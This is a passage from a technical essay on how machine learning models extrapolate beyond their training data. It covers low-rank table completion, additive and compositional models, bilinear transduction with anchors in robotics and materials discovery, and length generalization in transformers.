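and nobody has observed $M_{22}$, the recruits on the new jobs. Every recruit and every new job appears somewhere in the training data, but never together, so the density ratio is infinite and reweighting can't help. The problem is more general than it looks, because under certain conditions one can turn other out-of-support inputs into unseen combinations of familiar parts, as Netanyahu and colleagues show.

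### One missing entry

The smallest case has two workers and two jobs.

| | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker | 2 | 4 |
| Recruit | 3 | ? |

If the table has rank one, each entry is a number for the worker times a number for the job. The recruit took 1.5 times as long as the experienced worker on the old job, so the missing entry is 1.5 × 4 = 6. If the table is additive, each entry is a number for the worker plus a number for the job. The recruit took one hour longer on the old job, so the missing entry is 4 + 1 = 5. Both assumptions fit the three observed entries exactly, so the choice between 5 and 6 depends entirely on the assumption.

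Additive tables also have rank at most two, since $a + b = a \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot b$ is a sum of two products. But assuming only that the rank is at most two does not determine the missing entry of a 2×2 table, because every 2×2 table satisfies that assumption. Filling in an entry under this weaker assumption requires more observed rows and columns.

### Completing a whole block

Suppose that the fully observed block $M_{11}$ has the same rank as the whole table. Then every recruit's row is a weighted sum of the experienced workers' rows. The old jobs reveal the weights, since $M_{21} = W M_{11}$, and one solution is $W = M_{21} M_{11}^{+}$, where $M_{11}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse (a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix). Applying the same weights to the new jobs gives

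$$M_{22} = M_{21}\, M_{11}^{+}\, M_{12}.$$

Other weights may fit the old jobs equally well, but they give the same answer because each new job's column in $M_{12}$ is a weighted sum of the old jobs' columns in $M_{11}$.

For example, suppose two experienced workers take 1 and 2 hours on the first old job, 2 and 3 on the second, and 5 and 6 on a new job. A recruit takes 4 and 5 hours on the old jobs. The recruit's row is −2 times the first worker's row plus 3 times the second's, so the prediction for the new job is −2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 8 hours. This table is additive, so assuming additivity also gives 8. The rank-two assumption is enough to find this answer when there is a second experienced worker and a second old job.

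The formula fails if $M_{11}$ has lower rank than the table. Suppose every job takes one hour, except that the new jobs require a machine the recruits can't operate. Every observed time is then one hour, so the formula predicts one hour for the recruits on the new jobs too, but the true time might be ten. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example like this, where the missing entries are $1 + \gamma^2$ and all the others are 1. Always predicting 1 gives zero training error but a squared error of $\gamma^4$ on the missing block.

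Even when the ranks match, a nearly redundant block magnifies errors. If the second experienced worker in the earlier example were only 0.1 hours slower than the first, the weights would be −29 and 30 instead of −2 and 3. With exact data, the prediction would still be 8 hours, but an error of 0.1 hours in the second worker's time on the new job would change the prediction by 3 hours.

### Tables that are only approximately low-rank

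The *singular values* of a table, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure the strength of the rank-one patterns that add up to it. Making the two experienced workers more alike reduced the smaller singular value of $M_{11}$ from 0.24 to 0.03. In real data, the singular values usually decline gradually, so someone completing the table has to choose how many patterns to keep. Leaving out weak patterns loses information, but keeping them magnifies the noise.

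When entries are missing at random, existing theory only requires that the singular values have a finite sum. When entries are missing systematically, as in the four-block problem, earlier results required either an exact low rank or a sharp drop in the singular values. A sharp drop makes it obvious how many patterns to keep and prevents noise from mixing the last pattern kept with the first one left out. Classical bounds on this mixing divide the size of the noise by the gap $\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$, which is tiny when the singular values decline gradually.

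Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound that uses the relative gap, $\delta_k = (\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1})/\sigma_k$. Let $\hat M$ be an estimate of $M$, and let $\hat M_{[k]}$ and $M_{[k]}$ be the two tables cut off after $k$ patterns. If the largest singular value of $\hat M - M$ is at most $\eta\,\sigma_k \delta_k$ for some $\eta$ below 1, then

$$\|\hat M_{[k]} - M_{[k]}\|_F \le \frac{9\,\|\hat M - M\|_F}{\delta_k\,(1-\eta)},$$

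where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each singular value is half the one before, starting from 1/2, the ordinary gap at $k = 10$ is about 0.0005, but the relative gap is always 1/2. With $\eta = 1/2$, cutting off the table multiplies the error by at most 36. The ordinary gap still matters, since $\sigma_k\delta_k$ is equal to it, but it only limits how much noise the theorem tolerates and no longer magnifies that noise.

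Their extrapolation theorems also apply to inputs that don't form a finite table. They rest on three main assumptions:

- **Bilinear representation.** The average label for a pair $(x, y)$ is an inner product $\langle f^\star(x), g^\star(y)\rangle$, both in training and in testing. The two vectors can have infinitely many coordinates.
- **Coverage.** The training distribution covers three of the four blocks, with a bounded density ratio on each, and the test distribution contains nothing outside the four blocks.
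- **Covariance.** There is a number $\kappa$ such that, in every direction, the average squared size of $f^\star(x)$ over the new $x$ is at most $\kappa$ times its average over the familiar $x$. The same holds for $g^\star$ and $y$.

The third assumption means that every feature present in the unseen block also appears in the fully observed one. In the machine example, the feature for being unable to operate the machine has size zero for all the experienced workers and a positive size for the recruits, so no $\kappa$ is large enough. The condition concerns the true features, which nobody observes, and it can't be confirmed from the three observed blocks. In the machine example, those blocks would look the same if every job in the table took one hour.

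The error bound also depends on how quickly the singular values decline. In suitable coordinates, the vectors $f^\star(x)$ and $g^\star(y)$ have the same covariance matrix on the fully observed block. Its $i$-th eigenvalue, which is also the block's $i$-th singular value after suitable scaling, is assumed to be at most $C\,i^{-(1+\gamma)}$. The simplest method fits vectors with $r$ coordinates to all the training data at once. With unlimited data, the bound on its test error is proportional to $r^{6-2\gamma}$, which shrinks as $r$ grows only if $\gamma$ is above 3, so the tenth eigenvalue would have to be less than about a ten-thousandth of the first.

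This result also requires that the learned vectors be *well-conditioned*, meaning that none of their $r$ coordinates is nearly redundant on the fully observed block. Training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose every entry of the table is 1, and the model represents each worker and each job with two numbers. It could learn $(1, 0)$ for the experienced workers and the old jobs, and $(1, 1)$ for the recruits and the new jobs. The model would then fit all three observed blocks exactly but predict 2 for the missing block. The true table satisfies the covariance condition, and the error comes entirely from the second coordinate, which isn't needed to represent the table.

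Simchowitz and colleagues avoid this with a second stage of training:

1. Fit vectors with many more coordinates than necessary.
2. Using unlabeled pairs from the fully observed block, measure how strong each learned pattern is there. Keep only the strong ones, and stop where the relative gap is large enough.
3. Train a smaller model on the labeled data while also making it agree with the reduced model on the fully observed block.

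In the example, the invented feature is zero throughout the fully observed block, so the second step removes it. If $r$ is now the maximum number of patterns kept, the test error is at most a constant times $r^{-2\gamma}$, plus a term that becomes arbitrarily small with enough data. As $r$ grows, this bound shrinks for every positive $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, it falls as $r^{-2}$, whereas the one-stage bound grows as $r^4$. Both theorems assume that training finds the best fit in a given class of functions, and neither shows that gradient descent does so.

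### Additive functions

The additive assumption is stronger than the bilinear one, but it requires much less data. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study functions of the form $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be any functions at all. They ask how far apart two such functions can be on the test distribution $Q$ if they nearly agree on the training distribution $P$. For a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, let $d$ be the difference between any two of its members. The answer is the largest possible ratio of the average squared difference in testing to that in training,

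$$\tau = \sup_{d} \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[d(x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_P[d(x)^2]}.$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every bounded function, $\tau$ is the largest density ratio, which is infinite whenever the test data include a new combination. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only additive functions, $\tau$ can be finite even with new combinations.

With discrete inputs, the workers and jobs can be drawn as nodes of a graph, with an edge joining each worker and job that appear together in the training data. The data determine an additive function on every pair exactly when this graph is connected. If two additive functions agree on the training data, their difference has the form $a(x_1) + b(x_2)$ and is zero on every edge. If $a$ equals $c$ for one worker, $b$ must equal $-c$ for each of that worker's jobs, $a$ must equal $c$ for everyone else who has done those jobs, and so on. In a connected graph this reaches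 every worker and job, so the difference is zero even on pairs that never occurred. For a 100×100 table, 199 of the 10,000 entries can be enough to connect the graph.

The guarantee fails if the drawing has two separate parts, even if every worker and every job appears in training. Suppose day workers do only day jobs and night workers do only night jobs. Adding an hour to each night worker's contribution and subtracting an hour from each night job's leaves all the observed times unchanged, but it changes the predictions for night workers on day jobs.

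Dong and Ma also prove a version for approximate agreement. If $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix built from the training distribution (its normalized signless Laplacian), then

$$\tau \le \frac{2}{\lambda_2} \max_{i,t} \frac{Q(x_i = t)}{P(x_i = t)}.$$

The density ratios now involve one input at a time, and $\lambda_2$ is zero exactly when the drawing falls into separate parts. For the 2×2 table with three equally common entries, $\lambda_2$ is 0.5 and the largest ratio is 3, so the bound on $\tau$ is 12. The true value is 9. The prediction for the missing entry adds two observed entries and subtracts the third, so three errors of size $e$ can combine into one of size $3e$.

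Similar results hold for Gaussian inputs. Dong and Ma give the example of a model trained to predict lightning storms on the American west coast, where the rainy season is also the cold season, and then used on the east coast. Temperature and rainfall may each cover similar ranges on the two coasts, but the combinations differ. An additive model still extrapolates if the two inputs are not perfectly correlated in training. Since Gaussian inputs can take any value, this result covers combinations that were very rare in training but not impossible ones.

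Ordinary networks have no such guarantee. Dong and Ma show that when the test distribution extends outside the training support, there are generally two-layer networks that agree perfectly on the training distribution but differ widely on the test distribution.

### Other known rules for combining parts

Addition is only one way to combine parts. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider targets of the form

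$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where the rule $C$ is known and the model has to learn the component functions $\varphi_k$. In their experiments, each $z_k$ gives the position, shape, size and color of a small figure called a sprite, $\varphi_k$ draws it, and $C$ places one drawing over the other.

They prove that a model with the correct $C$ extrapolates to every combination if it fits the training distribution exactly, every value of every $z_k$ occurs somewhere in training, and the training data determine how each component changes with its input (some technical conditions must also hold). By the chain rule, the observed change in the picture is the change in the component multiplied by the derivative of $C$. When one sprite hides another, that derivative is zero for the hidden pixels, so each pixel of the rear sprite must be visible in at least one training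 image with that same rear sprite.

In the main experiment's training images, one sprite varied while the other stayed in a base configuration (the front sprite had two). The compositional model had an $R^2$ of 0.957 on the training distribution and 0.951 over all combinations. An ordinary network of similar size had 0.948 and −0.500, so over all combinations it did worse than always predicting the average. The ordinary network reached 0.931 when the training images covered all combinations, which shows that it could represent the target.

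Breaking the conditions usually caused the expected failures. When the training data left out a range of positions for one sprite, the errors appeared in that range. When the two sprites were always nearly alike and overlapped heavily, $R^2$ fell to 0.589. But a model with transparent pixels reached 0.979 even though it can't satisfy the visibility condition, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

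Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalization, with a proof checked by the program Lean 4. The model's structure must match the way the task combines its parts, and each component must encode only what it needs from the training data. If the condition is necessary, any guarantee of compositional generalization must assume something about how the parts combine.

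### Learning the parts from images alone

Wiedemer and colleagues gave their models each sprite's properties as inputs. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies models that see only the images. An encoder turns each image into a few numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image as a sum of separate pictures, each generated from its own subset of the numbers.

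Perfect reconstruction provably forces each share of the numbers to describe one true part of the scene. The decoder is then correct for every combination of parts that appeared separately in training. The theorem requires that each true picture also be a sum of pictures of its parts, that each part's picture determine its own share of the numbers, and that one can move between any two training scenes without leaving the training range. It also requires the true decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear.

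This last condition is the opposite of the one for ReLU networks, where linear targets were the easy case. If an image is a linear function $Az$ of its true factors $z$, then for any invertible matrix $V$, a decoder $AV$ with factors $V^{-1}z$ is also additive and reconstructs every image perfectly. Its factors can be arbitrary mixtures of the true ones, so recombining them may not recombine the objects.

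Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on images of two balls that moved up and down. The training set contained no images with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder and a non-additive one both reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive one could generate images with both balls in the upper half. On images outside the training range, the match between learned and true positions scored 89.5 out of 100 for the additive model and 73.7 for the non-additive model.

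A sum of pictures can't represent one ball hiding another, so the theory excludes overlapping objects. It also excludes objects that look identical, because exchanging them doesn't change the image. In a further experiment, the additive model was worse at identifying the balls when the training range was disconnected. The decoder also produces an image even when a combination of familiar parts is impossible in the real world.

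### Inferring interactions from noise

Additive models cannot represent interactions, such as two drugs that are much more effective together than their separate effects would suggest. If the training data vary only one factor at a time, the average response doesn't reveal such interactions. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try to infer them from the noise, using the model

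$$Y = \sum_{j} f_j(X_j) + \sum_{k} g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Because the noise enters before the nonlinear function $g_k$, it has the same kind of effect as a small change in the inputs. How the response reacts to noise therefore indicates how it would react to a second factor.

Suppose the times in the 2×2 table vary from day to day. If the spread is 10% of the average in all three observed entries, the noise multiplies the time. This suggests that the other factors multiply too, which would make the missing entry 6. If the spread is the same number of hours in every observed entry, the factors probably add, which would make the missing entry 5. Both inferences assume that the noise acts in the same way as the other factors. The factors could add even if times vary more on longer jobs, and the same reasoning would then wrongly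 give 6.

Šola and colleagues prove that the distribution of responses to single factors determines the response to every combination within the same ranges. They assume that the interaction part increases steadily with the noise, that the noise is unbounded inside each interaction, and that each interaction involves a different set of factors. Each $g_k$ must also be built from exponentials and polynomials without being a polynomial itself, which excludes simple cases such as a square. The neural networks in their experiments don't enforce all these conditions.

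They tested the method, called DExtrI, on two drug screens, training on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. They also used it to predict a small network's error rate from five training settings. For each of eight datasets, they trained DExtrI on 39 measurements in which only one setting varied at a time. The table gives the mean squared error on the combinations for both drug screens and two of the eight datasets.

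| Test | DExtrI | Additive network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil drug screen | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC drug screen | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Training settings, credit data | 1.66 | 2.26 | 4.08 |
| Training settings, blood donation data | 3.38 | 3.12 | 2.65 |

DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of the eight datasets, though another method did about as well on two of them. On the blood donation data, even linear regression did better, with an error of 2.21. Šola and colleagues attribute this to an unusually flat response, which leaves little for an interaction to explain. On the drug screens, an error of 1 equals the variance of the single-drug responses, so predictions for combinations were rough even where DExtrI did best.

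The number of interaction terms is also hard to choose. Šola and colleagues usually use one, because extra terms rarely helped. They note that it is hard to tell from single-factor data whether the number is wrong, and that performance on held-out test data is a better guide. Getting that test data here requires measuring some of the combinations.

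## Predicting from differences to known examples

Netanyahu and colleagues turn an input larger than anything in the training data into a new combination of familiar parts by rewriting it as a training example, which they call the *anchor*, plus a difference. Suppose the training inputs run from 20 to 40 and the new input is 45, which can be written as 38 + 7. The anchor 38 lies in the training range, and many pairs of training inputs are 7 apart, such as 22 and 29. But this anchor and difference never occurred together in training, because their sum is out of range. Predicting the answer at 45 is then like filling in the missing block of a table, with anchors as rows and differences as columns. The method, *bilinear transduction*, does this with a low-rank model.

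### Anchors as rows, differences as columns

Suppose the target is $2^x$ and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. Each entry of the table is the target evaluated at the sum of the anchor and the difference, with a question mark where that sum is not a training input.

| Anchor | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | ? | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | ? | 2 | 4 | 8 | ? |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | ? | ? |

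Wherever both rows have an entry, the row for anchor 3 is twice the row for anchor 2. If the table has rank one, the entry for anchor 3 and difference +1 must be 2 × 8 = 16, which is the correct value of $2^4$. Anchor 3's row is also four times anchor 1's, so the entry for +2 is 4 × 8 = 32, or $2^5$. The data for the two workers and two jobs were consistent with both adding and multiplying. These data rule out adding, because the rows for anchors 1 and 2 differ by 2 in one column and by 4 in the next, whereas two rows of an additive table differ by the same amount in every column.

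For continuous inputs, two neural networks replace the rows and columns. One turns the difference $\Delta x$ into a vector $f(\Delta x)$ of $p$ numbers, the other turns the anchor $x'$ into a vector $g(x')$ of the same length, and the prediction is their inner product. Training uses every ordered pair of examples and minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} \ell\big(\langle f(x_i - x_j),\, g(x_j)\rangle,\; y_i\big),$$

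so 1,000 examples give 999,000 pairs.

For a new input $x$, the method looks for training inputs $x_i$ for which $x - x_i$ is within a distance $\rho$ of a difference between two training inputs. It picks one at random as the anchor and returns $\langle f(x - x_i), g(x_i)\rangle$. The anchor doesn't have to be the training example most similar to $x$, and its label affects the prediction only through what $g$ learned in training.

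### Three assumptions and a bound

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, which carry over from the four-block completion problem:

- The pairs of differences and anchors in the test lie within four blocks. Training covers three of these, and no density ratio exceeds $\kappa$.
- The target is exactly an inner product $\langle f^\star(\Delta x), g^\star(x')\rangle$ of two vectors with $p$ coordinates, and its absolute value never exceeds $M$.
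- None of the $p$ coordinates is redundant on the fully observed block. Let $\sigma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $f^\star f^{\star\top}$ there, multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $g^\star g^{\star\top}$. It must be positive.

If the training risk (the average squared error) is at most $\sigma^2/(4\kappa)$, then

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} \cdot \kappa^2\left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right).$$

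In their main text, Netanyahu and colleagues require each eigenvalue to be at least $\sigma^2$, but their proof uses the product of the eigenvalues. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) also uses the product when it restates the theorem.

For $\kappa = 2$ and $M/\sigma = 3$, the factor is $4 \times (1 + 64 \times 81) = 20{,}740$, and its square root is 144, so the bound allows a typical error 144 times as large in testing as in training. Always predicting zero gives an error of at most $M$, so the bound is only informative once the typical training error is below 0.7% of $M$. The condition on the training risk is much less restrictive, since at its limit of $\sigma^2/(4\kappa)$ the bound on the test risk is 288 times $M^2$.

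In the theorem, $p$ is both the length of the learned vectors and the exact rank of the target. The theorem gives no guarantee for a model whose vectors are longer than that rank, for the same reason that two numbers per worker and job could spoil the table filled with ones. Netanyahu and colleagues used 32 coordinates for each output in their larger experiments, where nobody knows the true rank, so any success there must depend partly on effects of training that the theorem doesn't describe.

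### Rank alone does not explain the results on polynomials

The rank of a function of one variable is the number of products needed to write its value at $x' + \Delta$. For the exponential it is one, since $e^{x' + \Delta} = e^{x'} e^{\Delta}$. For the sine it is two:

$$\sin(x' + \Delta) = \sin x' \cos\Delta + \cos x' \sin\Delta.$$

The square needs three products, $x'^2 \cdot 1 + 2x' \cdot \Delta + 1 \cdot \Delta^2$. In general, the Taylor expansion of a polynomial $P$ of degree $d$ around the anchor,

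$$P(x' + \Delta) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \frac{P^{(k)}(x')}{k!}\,\Delta^k,$$

has $d + 1$ terms, so the rank is at most $d + 1$.

Low rank should therefore make polynomials of moderate degree easy, but the experiments showed the opposite. Netanyahu and colleagues trained networks on inputs from 20 to 40 and tested them from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50. Bilinear transduction accurately continued two periodic functions. It also continued a function whose pattern repeats every three units and grows taller each time, while a network with built-in shift symmetry failed on that function. Ordinary networks failed on these functions, even though they also had sine features. Bilinear transduction did much worse on a polynomial of degree 8, trained from −1 to 1 and tested out to ±1.6.

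The paper's explanation is that periodic functions have symmetries that induce low rank. But the polynomial has rank at most 9, while a triangle wave, one of the successful targets, has no finite rank. Only finite combinations of polynomials, exponentials and sine waves have finite rank, and none of them has corners. Still, a constant plus a single sine wave accounts for 98.6% of the triangle wave's variance, so a table of rank three comes close. Distance isn't the explanation either, because the polynomial's test inputs were at most 0.3 data widths outside the training range, compared with half a width for the waves.

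A likelier cause is that small errors grow quickly outside the range. Two polynomials of degree 8 can stay within 0.001 of each other between −1 and 1 and still differ by 2.2 at 1.6, where the true value in this experiment was 2.6. So even someone who knew the degree would need a nearly perfect fit to extrapolate accurately. By contrast, two sine waves of the same frequency that stay within 0.001 of each other over a full period do so everywhere.

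In the theorem, this sensitivity appears as a small $\sigma$. For a sine observed over whole periods, $M/\sigma$ is 2. For the polynomial, the highest power contributes very little to the fully observed block, so $\sigma$ is at most about 0.00003, while $M$ is at least 3. This puts the factor in the bound above $10^{21}$. Low rank therefore gives no useful guarantee here, although a large upper bound doesn't prove that the method fails.

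### A reach of one data width

Training inputs from 20 to 40 are at most 20 apart, so the differences seen in training run from −20 to 20. The anchors also run from 20 to 40, so predictions can reach from 0 to 60, one data width beyond the training range on each side. An input of 61 differs from every anchor by at least 21, which never occurred in training. In experiments by Netanyahu and colleagues, predictions were accurate for about one data width beyond the training range and no further.

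The amount of data supporting a prediction shrinks well before that limit. To predict at $40 + s$ from an anchor $a$, the difference has to be $40 + s - a$. The other anchors in the fully observed block must also have occurred with this difference, so none can exceed $a - s$. The other differences in the block must have occurred with the anchor $a$, so none can exceed $40 - a$. Any sum of an anchor and a difference from the block therefore lies between 20 and $40 - s$, so the spread of the anchors plus the spread of the differences cannot exceed $20 - s$. For a prediction at 50, the two spreads add up to at most 10. At 60, the block is a single entry, which is only enough to complete a table of rank one.

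One could try to extend the range further by using predictions as new anchors. Since the model doesn't use an anchor's label directly, this would mean adding the predictions to the training set and training $f$ and $g$ again. The range would grow from a width of 20 to 60 in the first round and to 180 in the second. But the model would then be trained on its earlier errors as if they were correct labels. With the factor computed above, and if $M$ stays the same, a typical error of 0.001% of $M$ could grow to 0.14% after one round and 21% after two. This is a worst case, and the errors would probably be far smaller for a well-learned periodic function. For the polynomial, the method failed in the first round.

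Chaining is simpler when the model takes the anchor's output as an input. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the anchor idea to whole tasks in this way. In its introductory example, the training data contains cannon shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and the target needs a speed of 65. An ordinary network's shot falls short. The paper's model takes the trajectory at 60 as the anchor and applies a learned change for a speed increase of 5, and its shot reaches the target.

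For tasks that can be ordered by complexity, Ousherovitch and Wang propose a learned operator that builds the solution at level $L$ from the solution at level $L - 1$. In principle, its output could serve as the next anchor without retraining, though errors would then accumulate, as with any repeated step. Their example is a polynomial of degree 9, which is its degree-8 part plus $c_9x^9$. The operator receives the new coefficient $c_9$ as part of the description of the change, so the information about what is new in the harder task must come from outside the operator. When no description is given, they infer one from a few solved examples of the target task. They also require the target to be connected to the training tasks by changes like those seen in training.

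### Grasping, pushing and a simulated hand

Netanyahu and colleagues tested bilinear transduction on four kinds of task:

- **Grasping.** The model predicts where to grasp a mug, bottle or teapot. Training objects were rotated by up to 216° and scaled by 0.7 to 1.3. Test objects had the remaining rotations, scales from 1.3 to 1.6 and positions further out.
- **Reaching and pushing.** A simulated robot arm moves to a goal, or pushes an object there. Training goals were on one side of the table and test goals on the other.
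- **Slider.** The robot strikes a ball so that it rolls to a fixed target. The ball's mass ran from 60 to 130 in training and from 5 to 15 in testing.
- **Dexterous hand.** A simulated hand with 30 control signals carries a ball to a target, again in a new part of the space.

The table gives the average error on the out-of-range tests. "Plain transduction" also uses an anchor and a difference but feeds both into one ordinary network instead of taking an inner product.

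| Task | Linear | Ordinary network | Plain transduction | Bilinear transduction | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, all objects | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 | – |
| Reaching | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Pushing | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Slider | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
| Dexterous hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

Rewriting the input helped little by itself, so the inner product seems to account for most of the improvement. On the pushing task, it reduced the error from 0.159 to 0.020, close to that of the expert who supplied the demonstrations. On the dexterous hand, the error was less than half of any other method's but still four times the expert's.

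Reaching was easy enough that a linear model did as well as bilinear transduction. The same was true of grasping when the tests changed only rotation or only scale. For a rotated mug, the linear model's error was 0.005, compared with 0.010 for bilinear transduction and 0.066 for the ordinary network. Bilinear transduction had a clear advantage only when rotation, position and scale all changed together.

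The results also depend on preprocessing. With a layer of sine features added to every model, bilinear transduction was still best or nearly best on grasping, reaching and pushing. But on the slider task its error rose to 0.256, compared with 0.134 for plain transduction and 0.151 for the ordinary network. In all of these tasks, the test conditions stayed within one data width of the training range, where the method should work best.

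### Materials with record properties

This approach suits the search for unusually stiff or heat-resistant materials, because the best candidates should have higher values than any known example. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) held out the 5% of materials or molecules with the highest value of a property and trained on the rest. During training, the anchor always had a lower value than the material or molecule being predicted, so the model was trained to predict values above the anchor's.

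On the held-out materials, bilinear transduction had the lowest average error for 10 of 12 properties of solids and all four properties of molecules. In one large database, its error on the bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, was 45.8 gigapascals, compared with 57.8 for the next best method, a network called CrabNet. It also recognized 50% of the out-of-range materials as out of range, while CrabNet recognized 31%. But on the yield strength of steels, which had only 312 examples, no method recognized any of the out-of-range steels.

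Inside the training range, however, CrabNet was more accurate than bilinear transduction on all 12 properties of solids. For the same bulk modulus data, CrabNet's error in this range was 10.2 gigapascals, compared with 19.4 for bilinear transduction. Someone screening for record values may accept the larger error, but bilinear transduction isn't a better predictor in general.

A material can be very unlike the anchor used to predict its properties. In one case, the model predicted the bulk modulus of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium from a compound of bismuth, holmium and palladium. The difference between these two compounds is close to a difference in the training data, between a compound of boron, rhenium and thorium and one of bismuth, dysprosium and palladium. Uranium is near thorium in the periodic table, and holmium is next to dysprosium.

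These results are less clear evidence about extrapolation in the sense of the theorem. Segal and colleagues selected test materials by their property values, not their compositions, so the test inputs may well lie within the range of the training inputs. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees may not fully apply.

### When subtraction has a meaning

The method needs a representation in which subtracting one input from another captures how they differ. Segal and colleagues used fixed chemical descriptors, while Netanyahu and colleagues summarized each object's point cloud in 12 numbers that give its center and three principal directions. Netanyahu and colleagues name the need for such a representation as a main limitation.

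The low rank can disappear if the difference is defined poorly. Kepler's third law makes a planet's period proportional to $x^{1.5}$, where $x$ is the size of its orbit. With ordinary differences, $(x' + \Delta)^{1.5}$ isn't a finite sum of products. With ratios, which are differences between logarithms, $(x'r)^{1.5} = x'^{1.5}\,r^{1.5}$ has rank one. If the training inputs run from 1 to 10, ordinary differences allow predictions for inputs up to 19, while ratios allow them up to 100. As with the planet data, though, someone has to know to use logarithms.

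Even in a suitable representation, some pairs are not useful to compare. The difference between a mug and a teapot, for example, is little help in predicting where to grasp either one. In the grasping experiments, Netanyahu and colleagues therefore trained only on pairs of the same kind of object. In a comparison on all three objects, dropping this restriction raised the out-of-range error from 0.027 to 0.068. A model that learned from 600 labeled pairs which pairs to use reduced the error to 0.024.

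### Robots that work from camera images

Jung and colleagues tackle both problems for robots with cameras. Differences between raw images mean little, so they take differences between image features, which come from a frozen vision network trained on other data. They also train a scorer to choose anchors from which the model predicts held-out actions well. Their third change is for tasks with several right actions, where bilinear transduction's single answer can be a useless average of two good ones. *Bilinear Flow Policy* instead starts from random noise and moves it toward an action in small steps, with an inner product of two learned vectors giving the direction of each step.

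On seven simulated settings with goals outside the training range, the new method succeeded in 79% of attempts. Bilinear transduction with the same visual features succeeded in 58%, and an otherwise similar policy without anchors in 30%. Across five tasks, the new method's success averaged 76% with frozen visual features and 45% when the vision network was trained from scratch with the policy. The frozen features didn't help the policy without anchors, so their benefit seems to come from making differences meaningful.

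On two real tasks, placing a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube, the average success rates were 50%, 39% and 18%, in the same order. The pipette demonstrations covered 10 holes of a 32-hole rack, and the tests used the other 22. In the mug task, failures were more common the further the plate was from its training positions.

Jung and colleagues also found that error inside the training range helped predict error outside it. They compared saved versions of models trained for the same task. The fifth of versions with the highest error on held-out data from inside the range ranked, on average, 48 percentile points worse outside it than the fifth with the lowest. For the policy without anchors, the two errors had no consistent relationship. For a given model, predictions were also worse when the difference from the anchor was unlike those in training. How unlike it is can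 be checked before the robot attempts a new goal, without knowing the right action. But the goal has to be a short list of numbers, such as the plate's coordinates. Jung and colleagues leave goals given as images or in words to future work.

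## Which sequence tasks transformers carry to greater lengths

Anchors and differences are of little use for strings of words or digits, which have no obvious subtraction. But a task on strings can follow the same rule at every length, and a transformer that learned the rule from short strings would also be right on long ones. Transformers achieve this *length generalization* on some tasks but not others. After training on short strings, they can tell whether a long string has more a's than b's, but they generally can't tell whether its number of a's is even, even though that only requires remembering one bit.

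Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer sequences than those they were trained on if a short program can solve the task using only operations that transformers can easily perform. This *RASP-L conjecture* is a leading explanation. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the conjecture precise with a small programming language, C-RASP, and proved a version of it for an idealized learner.

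### Counting programs

A C-RASP program computes a fixed list of values at every position of a string, each either a count or a yes-or-no answer. The program can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine answers with "and" and "not". The last yes-or-no answer in the list, taken at the string's final position, decides whether the program accepts the string.

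A transformer can count because an attention head that gives every position so far the same score averages the values at those positions. If each *a* contributes 1 and every other symbol 0, the average is the share of *a*'s, and comparing two shares gives the same answer as comparing two counts. Softmax weights spread out over long inputs, but that does no harm here.

The *majority* task is to decide whether a string has more a's than b's, and the *parity* task is to decide whether the number of a's is even. The table shows both for the string *abbaa*.

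| | a | b | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b's so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More a's than b's? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Even number of a's? | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A program can compute majority at any length with two counts and one comparison. The answer to parity, however, changes with every additional *a*. If the number of *b*'s stays fixed, a comparison such as "at least seven *a*'s" or "more *a*'s than *b*'s" changes its result only once as the number of *a*'s grows. A program with ten such comparisons can therefore change its answer at most ten times, too few to compute parity on strings with up to a hundred *a*'s.

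This argument covers only programs that don't count the results of other counts. Huang and colleagues prove that nested counting doesn't help either. They also allow programs to use positions through *local* operations, which look a fixed distance back, and *periodic* ones, which check, for example, whether a position is even. With these, a program can tell whether a string of only a's has even length, but it still can't compute parity once there are b's between the a's.

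| Task | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|
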